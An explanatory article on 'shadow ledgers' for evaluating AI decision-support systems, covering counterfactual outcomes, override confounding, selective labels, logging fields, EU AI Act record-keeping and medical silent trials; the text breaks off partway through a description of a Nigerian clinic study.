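# Shadow ledgers: tracking what following an AI system's advice would have produced

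## What a shadow ledger is and why logging outcomes is not enough

A shadow ledger is a dated record of the advice an AI system gives, the decision its user then makes, the outcome, and an estimate of what the outcome would have been if the user had followed the advice. Hospitals, courts and lenders use software to recommend decisions that a person then makes, and a shadow ledger is a way to find out whether the recommendations are good. An organisation can log the first three items as they occur. Most of the difficulty is in the fourth, which requires estimating something that never happened.

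Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes the case of an elderly woman who came to a hospital emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hospital protocol then required immediate intravenous fluids. The nurse, Adam Hart, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, concluded that her kidneys could not clear the fluid and that it might end up in her lungs, and refused to give it. A physician stepped in and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* lists the case as a near-harm episode and qualifies most of the details with "reportedly".

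The article doesn't say how the patient fared. Even if she recovered on dopamine, that would show very little about the advice, because she might also have recovered on fluids, perhaps more quickly, or she might have died of them. The good reason to think fluids would have been a mistake is the catheter, which Hart could see before there was any outcome to log.

### The parts of an entry

*Advice* is the action that the system recommends. It is easily confused with a forecast. In the Henderson case, the software flagged sepsis, and a hospital protocol turned the flag into an order for fluids. The distinction matters because a recommendation has effects of its own. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in only some cases and found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 40% in marginal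 cases.

The *decision* is what the user does, here giving dopamine. An *override* is a decision that departs from the advice after the user has seen it. The *outcome* is the result the ledger's keepers chose in advance to count, such as survival to discharge. A *counterfactual outcome* is what would have happened under a decision that nobody took. Statisticians write Y(d) for the outcome under decision d, so the woman in Henderson has one value for fluids and another for dopamine, and no one can observe both.

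The *benchmark decision* is the decision the ledger compares with the advice, usually what the user would have done without it. In Henderson, it is whatever the staff would have ordered had the flag never appeared, which the article does not record and which may not have been dopamine. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, base their account of deployment decisions on this comparison. They call a poor decision attributable to using the AI a "counterfactual miss" and a good one a "counterfactual hit". Someone has to fix the benchmark before the outcome is known, since a benchmark chosen afterwards can make almost any advice look good or bad. The benchmark is also hard to reconstruct because, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a loan officer who has seen the advice cannot go back and decide without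 it, although anyone can rerun an AI system on an old case.

"Shadow ledger" is not an established term for any of this. MarTech's *Why AI agent adoption is creating unseen risk across the enterprise* uses it for something else, the hidden liabilities that build up when AI agents make commitments no one authorised. The record described here joins several practices that grew up separately:

- A silent trial runs a system on live cases while hiding its output from those who decide. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, cite one that caught a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants performing worse than expected, partly because the patients' ages differed from those in its training data.
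- An override audit goes back over the decisions that departed from the advice and checks how they turned out.
- A paper portfolio tracks the returns on investments that an adviser recommended and nobody bought.
- Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision rule would have performed from data produced under another.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

The ledger's entries allow three comparisons. Comparing people working alone with people who have the AI's advice measures what deploying the system achieves. Comparing people alone with the AI alone measures how good the advice would be if everyone always took it. The third comparison is between cases where users followed the advice and cases where they overrode it.

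A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, bears on the first two. A judge there decides whether to release an arrestee on a signature or impose cash bail, and a risk-scoring formula recommends one or the other. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases in which the judge was randomly assigned to see the recommendation or not. Without seeing it, the judge departed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, but the judge still went against it in about a quarter of cases, and the rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge in one respect, imposing cash bail on more people who would not have committed a new crime if released. These are interim data from one court, so they are more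 useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about bail.

The two comparisons can give opposite results. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases on paper and had a panel of five experts rate every possible treatment. Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, though the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. A hospital that judged the tool only by its advice would reject it, even though the results of physicians using it show no sign of harm and possibly a gain.

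Comparing followed advice with overridden advice is the easiest of the three, because an ordinary log already contains all the necessary data. It is also the most likely to mislead, because users decide which advice to follow.

### A thousand patients

An invented hospital has 1,000 patients, 700 mildly ill and 300 severely ill. Bad outcomes occur in 3% of mild cases and 20% of severe cases whatever the doctors do, so following the AI's advice changes no one's outcome. The doctors follow it in most mild cases and override it in most severe ones.

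| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Bad outcomes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the advice | 18 of 600 | 20 of 100 | 38 of 700 (5.4%) |
| Doctor overrode the advice | 3 of 100 | 40 of 200 | 43 of 300 (14.3%) |

In the log, patients fared far better when doctors followed the system's advice, but only because the doctors overrode it for the sickest patients. A manager who applied the 5.4% rate to the 300 overridden patients would expect about 16 bad outcomes instead of 43 and would blame the doctors for the other 27, even though none of those was avoidable.

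Comparing the followed and overridden groups can hide real harm. If following the advice raised every patient's risk by half, to 4.5% for mild cases and 30% for severe ones, the followed group would have 57 bad outcomes in 700, or 8.1%, and would still look much safer than the overridden group. The comparison can also make useless advice look dangerous. If the doctors had overridden 300 mild cases and followed the advice everywhere else, the rate of bad outcomes would be 10.3% in the followed group and 3% in the overridden group. In this example, comparing mild cases with mild cases and severe with severe fixes the problem. Real ledgers rarely record everything the doctor noticed, so they need weighting, or bounds on how much the missing information could change the result.

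The same thing has happened with placebos. The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs that enrolled men between 1966 and 1969, gave 2,787 of them a placebo. Those who took it faithfully had a five-year survival rate 10.9 percentage points higher than those who did not, although the pill presumably did nothing to keep them alive. The statistical adjustments available in 1980 could not remove the difference, and many researchers took this as proof that no one should compare adherers with non-adherers. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, are more hopeful. Their earlier reanalysis had cut the gap to 2.5 points, and their newer estimates run from −0.7 to 4.5, with wide margins of error. But they had 39 measurements on each man at the start and new ones every four months, which is more than most logs of AI advice contain.

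Sepsis research offers several comparisons of this kind, of varying quality. The survey *Glucocorticoid therapy for sepsis in the AI era* reports intensive-care mortality of 22.38% where doctors' steroid decisions matched an algorithm's and 28.33% where they did not, and concludes that adherence to the algorithm reduced deaths. But the algorithm was applied to cases already in a database, so the doctors who agreed with it were not following its advice, and the raw rates cannot show that it reduced deaths. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison more carefully in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. They found lower odds of death where care had matched their model's rule for starting the drug vasopressin (an odds ratio of 0.81 after adjustment). They also tested how sensitive the result was to unrecorded differences between patients, and warned that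 such differences could still bias it.

Outcomes are no easier to interpret when staff do see the advice. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a Johns Hopkins team's evaluation of a sepsis alert in five hospitals. After adjusting for severity, the team found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours. Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly, so the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* treats the result as an association that hidden differences between patients might partly explain.

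### Selective labels

In some settings, the decision can prevent the outcome from happening at all. D'Amour once consulted for a microlending company that wanted to test an AI system against the records of its human loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the system would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. But if the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. The company could therefore measure how well the system avoided bad loans, but not how well it found good borrowers whom the officers had turned away.

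This is the problem of selective labels, in which decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. The name comes from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, but medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. The problem arises in bail as it does in lending, because a judge who imposes cash bail never learns what the arrestee would have done if released on a signature alone.

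The distortion can be severe. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs) using patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterization, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing, among untested patients. The proposed explanation is that doctors test a patient with an unremarkable ECG only when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. An unremarkable ECG can therefore be associated with disease among tested patients, and a model that learns this pattern will be wrong about untested ones. Because untested patients have no catheterization result, their scores used a different outcome, serious cardiac events within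 30 days. That probably accounts for some of the drop, but models trained on forms of the disease that do show on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709.

Counting only cases with known outcomes therefore means evaluating the system on a sample that its users picked. The most direct remedy is a withheld-advice group, a randomly chosen set of cases in which the system produces advice but the user doesn't see it. Because random selection makes these cases similar on average to the rest, a difference in average outcomes beyond what chance would produce is the effect of showing the advice.

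### Why keep one, and what makes it hard

Such a record lets an overseer judge an AI system by its results when they cannot judge its reasoning. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health, told Scientific American about a chest-worn sensor whose alerts flagged changes in vital signs without specifics, so nurses could not tell what had triggered them. The hospital ran the device alongside its existing monitors for about a year, then declined to adopt it because the alerts gave no clear advantage. It could decide this without knowing how the device produced any single alert. Joshi and colleagues argue for the same standard throughout medicine. They say that an AI system is an intervention on patients, and that its developers should test whether it improves patients' outcomes as well as whether it predicts accurately.

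Unseen outcomes are the first obstacle, and randomly withholding advice only partly solves it. Doing so shows how the advice affects the decisions people actually make, but not what would have happened if they had always followed the advice.

Physicians may also follow a recommendation only in part. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians who had not seen it. About a third of the time, those who saw it chose a neighbouring treatment, such as the recommended fluids with a different drug plan. When the recommendation was poor, these neighbouring choices were far more often optimal than choices further away. A ledger that only distinguishes "followed" from "overridden" cannot record such decisions accurately, and the researchers advise against that two-way split.

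Finally, advice can change the events it concerns. A correct warning may lead to treatment that prevents what it warned of, and the log will then show a false alarm. In Henderson, the flag led the charge nurse to have the patient put in a room and examined immediately, and the dispute over fluids brought a physician to her bedside. If she recovered, the alert may have helped her, even though the log entry would read "overridden".

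## What to write down when the advice is given

When the advice is given, whoever keeps a shadow ledger has to record what it was and what the person intended to do before seeing it. Each missing field rules out some later analysis. An organisation can look up most outcomes months later, but it cannot recover what a doctor meant to prescribe before an alert appeared, or what a language model recommended in a conversation that nobody saved.

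### The advice and its basis

The *time* of the advice proves that it came before the decision and the outcome. Without it, nobody can rule out that someone ran the system on an old case whose outcome they already knew. An entry needs to record separately when the system produced the advice, when the user saw it and when the user decided.

The *model version and full prompt* identify what produced the advice. If a supplier updates the model halfway through the year, an average over the year may fit neither version. For a language model, the full prompt includes the organisation's standing instructions, any documents the software retrieved and the user's question, whose wording can change the financial advice the model gives. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested trainee teachers with recommendations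 drafted by GPT-4, but had not archived the exact prompt or the settings that control randomness. This did little harm to the experiment, since the texts participants saw were fixed. In a ledger, the same omission would prevent anyone from checking whether a newer model gives better advice on the same case.

The *information available then* has to be a saved copy. Laboratory results arrive late and statistical offices revise their figures, so a reviewer who opens the live file a year later will judge the advice with hindsight. The copy should include what the user knew but the system may not have, such as the dialysis catheter in Henderson, because analysts need those details to compare similar cases.

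The next item is the *advice restated as a specific action*, with an amount and a deadline. If the entry is only "reduce the dose", nobody can tell whether a doctor who cut it by a tenth followed the advice. The entry also includes the *alternatives considered*, because advice can only be judged against other options. Without them, an analyst may credit the system for beating an option no one would have chosen.

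A *stated probability* makes it possible to check the system's calibration. If the system is well calibrated, about 80% of the outcomes it rates 80% likely will happen. Without the probability, a wrong prediction made with high confidence counts the same as one made at close to 50%. If the system gave no probability, the entry should include that fact, because a figure someone adds later will reflect what they have learned since.

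### The user's response and the outcome

Recording *whether the advice was shown* distinguishes a doctor who rejected an alert from one who never opened it. Without this field, nobody can measure the effect of showing the advice. The *user's own decision before seeing the advice* is the benchmark. If it is missing, the system may get credit for decisions that users would have made anyway.

The *action taken* should be as specific as the advice, so that a reviewer can see when someone followed only part of it. The *reason for any override* helps the reviewer tell good judgement from carelessness. Adam Hart, for example, refused to give fluids for a reason that another clinician could check.

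The keepers must choose the *outcome measure and its date* in advance. Suppose a share falls 8% in the three months after an adviser recommends it but is up 5% after a year. Someone who picks the date afterwards can report either a failure or a success, and owners have a reason to pick the success.

### The chance of being shown the advice, or of taking the action

*Double Clipping* (2023), a paper on evaluating systems such as online recommenders, lists the minimum record as the context, the action, the result and the probability of that action. Of these, ordinary logs most often lack the probability. Off-policy evaluation needs it because it uses logged cases to stand in for cases that never happened. If a rule chose an action in only one of every ten similar cases, each of those cases has to stand for ten, and an analyst who doesn't know the one-in-ten figure cannot weight them.

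If an organisation's software decides at random when to withhold the advice, the organisation knows the chance of showing it. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) treats the probabilities as known because the person who designs the log sets them. Doctors don't choose their actions at random, so analysts have to estimate the chance that a doctor will take a particular action from the other fields.

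Estimates can also replace probabilities that nobody saved. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) considers a system that always chose one advertisement on the first day and another on the second. If equally many visitors of the same kind came on both days, the log is as useful as one from a system that chose between the advertisements by tossing a coin. Patients seen before and after a software update may be less alike than those two groups of visitors.

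*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) points out that if a rule never takes an action, the log holds no information about that action's results. The paper's method uses cases near a rule's boundary, where very similar cases get different actions. A system that acts on a score should therefore log both the score and the cut-off.

### Three sample entries

These entries are invented.

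| Field | Prescription | Portfolio change | Policy recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026: advice and viewing 10:42, decision 10:44 | 3 March 2026: advice and viewing 19:05; decision 5 March | Advice and viewing 3 March 2026; decision 14 April |
| Version and prompt | Dosing software 7.1; order and test results saved | Chat model, February version; whole conversation saved | Report-writing model, January version; brief and source files saved |
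| Information available | Age 71, pneumonia, kidney function 35 mL/min | 400 Acme shares, 60% of savings; retires in 9 years | Five years of crash counts and traffic speeds for 12 streets |
| Advice as an action | Levofloxacin 750 mg every 48 hours, not every 24 | Sell 200 Acme shares by 13 March; put the proceeds in a global index fund | Cut the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h on all 12 streets by 1 June |
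| Alternatives | Another antibiotic; no change | Sell all; hold all | Speed cameras; no change |
| Stated probability | None | None | 70% that injury crashes fall by a tenth or more |
| Shown? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User's decision before advice | Every 24 hours | Hold all | Undecided |
| Action and reason | Cancelled the order at 10:44, re-entered it unchanged at 16:10: "severe infection" | Sold 100 shares and bought the fund: "tax bill" | 30 km/h on 5 streets: "bus delays on the others" |
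| Outcome and date | Alive and out of hospital on 2 April 2026 | Savings after tax and fees on 3 March 2027 | Injury crashes on the 12 streets, June 2026 to May 2027 |
| Chance | Shown: 90%. Action: unknown | Shown: 100%. Action: unknown |

The hospital withholds the advice at random in one case in ten to compare outcomes with and without the advice. The investor and the city always see the advice, so they will need other methods.

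### Turning free text into actions

Dosing software gives advice that is already specific, but a chat model is more likely to write something like: "You're very exposed to one company. I'd sell about half your Acme shares over the next week or so and move the money into a global index fund. Keep an eye on interest rates."

Someone first has to split this advice into its three recommendations: sell shares, buy the fund and watch interest rates. The entry should link the sale and the purchase because they belong together, but the investor could do one without the other.

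A coder then applies a written rule to each recommendation. A recommendation might count as scorable if it names an action, an amount and a deadline precisely enough for a stranger to check whether the user complied. The rule also has to define loose phrases, for instance that "about half" covers 40% to 60% and "the next week or so" means ten days. The ledger's keepers should write the rule before they see any outcomes, because afterwards they may be tempted to read "about half" in whichever way suits the result.

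"Keep an eye on interest rates" fails the test, so the coder marks it unscorable but leaves it in the ledger. Any success rate should appear alongside the share of advice that was unscorable. Otherwise, a system could improve its record by being vague whenever it was unsure.

Two coders should work separately, without knowing the outcomes, and then compare results. Agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each coder calls 80% of recommendations scorable, they would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.69.

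Raters can agree more often when the question is clear. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, three adjudicators judged diagnoses from physicians and from an AI system. Their agreement, measured with a version of κ for more than two raters, was about 0.90 for each set, and they settled disagreements by majority. When agreement is low, the keepers should rewrite the rule and code again before using the scores.

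### False acceptance

Even a precisely coded action can mislead if the log stops too early. In a *false acceptance*, the user is logged as accepting the advice but soon goes back to the original plan. The typical case is a doctor who cancels an order when an alert appears and then enters the same order again.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, looked for such cases in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, South Korea. Its medication alerts were lines of text that a doctor could ignore without clicking anything. The researchers sampled 382 alerts, 200 logged as overridden and 182 that were not, and read the patients' records. They counted an alert as overridden if the patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours.

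They counted 355 overrides, or 92.9%. The log had already classed at most 200 of these as overridden, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances, or 85%, were actually overrides. The sample covered only 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, so the share for other alerts may well be lower.

An earlier study by the same group used only log data and found an override rate of 61.9%. The gap between 61.9% and 92.9% is a poor measure of false acceptance, because the earlier study selected its alerts differently and the hospital had since changed the supplier of its drug database. The higher rate does not mean that the doctors were careless, since the reviewers judged 92.4% of their responses appropriate and only 7.3% of the alerts clinically appropriate. In six cases, the reviewers could not judge the response, and the system had not collected any reasons that might have let them decide.

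The reviewers' agreement was modest, with a κ of 0.47 on the alerts and 0.28 on the responses. The second figure may make their agreement look worse than it was. Two reviewers who each approve 92% of responses will agree on about 85% by chance, so even 89% agreement yields a κ of only about 0.25. A ledger should include the raw agreement as well as κ.

A short follow-up window misses late reversals, while a long one counts new decisions about a patient whose condition has changed. The keepers should set the window in advance for each kind of action. An investor who sells on Monday and buys back the following week needs a longer window than a doctor in an emergency department.

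### Asking for the user's decision first

Sometimes the benchmark decision is already on record. The Seoul alerts, for example, responded to an order the doctor had typed, and that order is the benchmark. But a chat model's advice or a risk score often reaches users before they have decided, so someone has to ask them what they would do without it.

Asking people afterwards what they would have decided without the advice doesn't work well, because advice shifts their judgement towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this shift among pathology experts. Someone who first estimates 20, sees advice of 40 and settles on 30 has moved half the distance and scores 0.5. The experts averaged 0.51, and the shift was larger under time pressure. It occurred whether the advice would improve their first estimate or make it worse.

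Recording people's first answers also makes it possible to tell useful reliance from harmful reliance. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) counts how often people switch to the AI's answer and how often they keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong. Both counts require a record of what people thought before they saw the AI's advice.

Asking people for their own answer before they see the advice may also improve their decisions. Yan gave trainee teachers classroom problems with AI recommendations, half of them misleading. When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who had recorded their own answer first had about 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer compared with those who had not. But people who answer first might anchor on that answer and resist good advice. When the recommendation was good, their odds were 0.82 times those of the other group, with a 95% confidence interval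 from 0.60 to 1.13, so the data are compatible with either no harm or a considerable loss. Earlier research is also mixed. According to the review in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often discount advice that is far from their initial view, but clinicians have moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice seems to take moderately more time. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with an AI system. Those who answered before consulting it took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who used it from the start, but the difference was not statistically significant. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant. Overall scores were similar, but physicians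 who used the AI from the start did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, so answering first may also lead to worse answers on those parts.

In the trial, physicians in the answer-first group pasted their answers into the AI system. It had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but its analysis still appeared to follow them. Whoever keeps a ledger should leave the user's first answer out of the prompt, or some of the recorded advice will repeat the user's own opinion.

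The form should also accept "undecided". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that this happened even when participants had money at stake. A form that forces a choice would create a similar problem by filling the benchmark with guesses that nobody would have acted on.

For most organisations, the sensible compromise is to ask users in a random sample of cases and log which cases were sampled. The Seoul department had 39,286 alerts in eleven months, nearly 120 a day, and a chat system used that often could not question its users every time. Random sampling also shows whether asking the question changes final decisions. Researchers in Nigerian clinics instead collected paired notes, written before and after the advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed 100 stored images unaided and, three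 months later, diagnosed them again in a new order with AI support. That delay isn't possible when a patient needs treatment the same day.

### Sealing entries and protecting privacy

An entry made in advance is weak evidence if someone can edit it later. A common safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a text and that changes if even one character does. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The organisation regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider, which stops it from rebuilding the whole chain unnoticed. It adds corrections as new entries and leaves the old ones unchanged.

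Sealing entries cannot prove that they are true or that people recorded the embarrassing cases, so software should automatically open a numbered entry whenever the system gives advice. The outcome should be added later as a separate, linked entry.

Permanent records conflict with privacy, since prompts may contain diagnoses, debts or names. One solution is to store personal details separately and put only a hash of them, computed with a secret random number, in the sealed chain. Deleting the details and the number leaves the chain intact, and an outsider without the number cannot test guesses about a person against the hash. Access to the logs also needs limits. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) describes a draft international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, under which an organisation decides who may read, write or delete logs and records user identities only where privacy permits.

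### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this logging for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and the courts (Annex III), and systems in products such as medical devices (Annex I).

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the rule on record-keeping. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result. For everything else, as the appliedAI Institute observes, the Act doesn't specify which data to record.

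The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and report risks and serious incidents. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers, who must also keep logs for at least six months.

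None of these duties is in force yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

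Article 72 separately requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, including through data from deployers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, this duty applies from 2 August 2026 for products under Section A of Annex I, because the postponement did not cover it. Its practical reach is uncertain for now because the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

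Technical standards may eventually add detail. The draft standard that VDE describes would require logs when people intervene in a system's operation, which could capture some overrides. But *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither this standard nor its European counterpart was final.

Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require a record of what users would have done without the advice, or of how their decisions turned out. The six-month minimum is too short for many ledgers. The city in the sample entry will not have its full crash figures until almost fifteen months after the advice, so it would need to keep its logs at least until then. It would also need grounds under data protection law for keeping any personal data in them.

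## Running the system where users cannot see its advice

An organisation can start a shadow ledger before anyone relies on the system by running a silent trial. Users cannot see the advice, so it cannot influence them. Every recorded decision is therefore a benchmark decision, and nobody has to ask users what they would have done alone. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" among the names for this practice. Joshi and colleagues recommend it as one of the checks to make before an expensive randomised trial.

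### How a silent trial works

The team first connects the system to the data it would use after launch. Live data arrive late, with gaps, or in a different format from the tidy files developers use for training. Real cases also give a language model fewer clues that someone is testing it.

The team then keeps the system's advice off the doctors' screens. A colleague could still mention it to them, so the people who record the advice should be separate from those who treat the patients. The team should also agree in advance whether any warning would be serious enough to tell the doctors about.

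Before the first case, the team decides which outcomes to measure, what counts as a correct prediction, when to check, what score would trigger an alert and what result would justify going live. If the outcome that matters takes years to appear, the team can measure an earlier one that correlates with it, as Joshi and colleagues suggest.

The rarer the outcome, the longer the system needs to run to collect enough cases. If one patient in fifty has the condition, 1,000 patients will include about 20 who have it. Each one the system misses lowers its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition that it flags, by about five percentage points.

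Next, the team compares the predictions with the outcomes and the advice with the decisions. The second comparison shows how many decisions the system could change. If its advice matched the doctors' decisions in 97 of 100 cases, following it every time would have changed only three decisions, which the team can review by hand.

Finally, someone decides whether to launch the system, repair it or drop it. A repaired system needs a second silent trial on new cases, because the team chose the repair to suit the old ones.

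### The kidney-obstruction model

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial that began in August 2020 at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The researchers' model read ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by poor drainage. It estimated which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery and which would recover on their own. These children usually have a scan every three to six months for several years, and some have painful tests that involve radiation, so a reliable early prediction could spare many children some of this testing.

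The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table also gives specificity, the share of unobstructed kidneys that the model does not flag.

| Version of the model | Tested on | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
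|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held-back scans from the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial, 523 scans | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side of kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added, image format corrected | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Same, retrained on both sets of data | Second silent trial, 711 scans | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

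On live cases, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. Anyone who had checked only for missed obstructions would have found none.

The team suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, the balance of left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different. Age and side mattered little, since adding them raised the AUC by only 0.01. The main cause was the file format, because the model had learned from JPEG images and the new ones were PNGs. Putting the new images through the same processing steps did not help, but saving them as JPEGs and reading them back in raised the AUC to 0.85.

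The recovery in AUC makes the repaired model look more useful than it was. At the second trial's specificity, it would have correctly flagged about 73 scans and wrongly flagged about 290. It would still have cleared more than half of the unobstructed kidneys, which could be worthwhile for a tool meant to reduce testing. Sensitivity was above 90% in every subgroup that included obstructed kidneys, but the 100% figure for girls came from only six scans.

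The outcome measure is a deeper problem. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, and they acknowledge that the decision to operate depends partly on surgeons' judgement and families' preferences. If a surgeon operated on a kidney that would have recovered anyway, a prediction of surgery still counted as correct. The trial therefore tested how well the model predicted surgeons' decisions to operate, which is not quite the same as predicting which patients needed surgery.

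### What a silent trial cannot show

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) points out that a silent trial can reveal how a system behaves locally and in real time, but not how clinicians will work with it in routine care. Clinicians can't accept or override advice they never see. In routine care, they may ignore a good system or trust a poor one too much, and a silent trial would not reveal either problem.

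Hiding the advice also leaves the ledger's fourth item, the counterfactual outcome, blank. This may not matter much for a forecast. If the software predicts that a patient will develop sepsis, the hospital can check later whether the patient does. Doctors never see the warning, so it cannot prompt them to give treatment that prevents the sepsis, although their usual care might still prevent it.

A recommendation is harder to judge. Suppose dosing software runs without showing doctors its advice, and its recommended dose differs from theirs for 200 of 1,000 patients. The hospital learns how those 200 fared on the doctors' doses, but not how they would have fared on the software's. It has outcomes under the recommended dose only for the other 800, whose treatment the advice would not have changed.

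A silent trial's results also go out of date as patients, equipment and software change. A withheld-advice group keeps a small silent trial running after launch. El Arab and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Schinkel and colleagues that monitored a model in real time while withholding its output from clinicians. Schinkel and colleagues found that performance stayed stable as clinical conditions changed.

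### What silent trials have measured

Most published silent trials have focused on statistical accuracy. Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues searched for trials reported between 2015 and 2025 in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Nature Health, 2026). Of the 891 articles they found, 75 met their criteria, and the great majority of those reported the AUC or similar measures, such as the share of alerts that were correct.

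Far fewer trials reported checking the system's output against the clinical facts on the spot, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. Researchers also paid less attention to how people would use the system or what patients and staff thought of it. The lack of checks is the more serious problem for a ledger, because an AUC is only as good as the outcome data used to calculate it. A precise AUC can hide a poor outcome measure, as the kidney model shows.

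Some trials used measures with no clinical value, according to Lana Tikhomirov in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). When the university published that statement in February, there were no formal guidelines for silent trials. An international consortium, Project CANAIRI (Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials), is preparing some. Its lead, Melissa McCradden, co-authored the kidney study and wants silent trials to become compulsory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

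The consortium thinks a trial should include data security, the choice of alert thresholds, fit with the daily workflow, fairness to local groups of patients and patient involvement (McCradden and colleagues). Examples like the kidney model make a good case for checking a system locally before launch, but there is less evidence for making any particular procedure compulsory. El Arab and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development and found no prospective trial that tested whether such safeguards improve patients' outcomes.

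### Two plans for the same patient

A 2025 experiment in Kano, Nigeria, showed the advice to one clinician and left the treatment to another. This made it possible to see how people responded to the advice without exposing patients to it. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked in two outpatient clinics with 21 community health workers. These workers hold a three-year diploma, and in understaffed public clinics they are sometimes the main provider of care. Each visit had five steps:

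1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions, including what to prescribe if a test came back positive.
2. A large language model (LLM) commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a second version, adopting whatever advice seemed right.
3. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment, which the LLM's comments did not influence.
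4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to eligible patients who had relevant symptoms and whose physician had not already ordered them.
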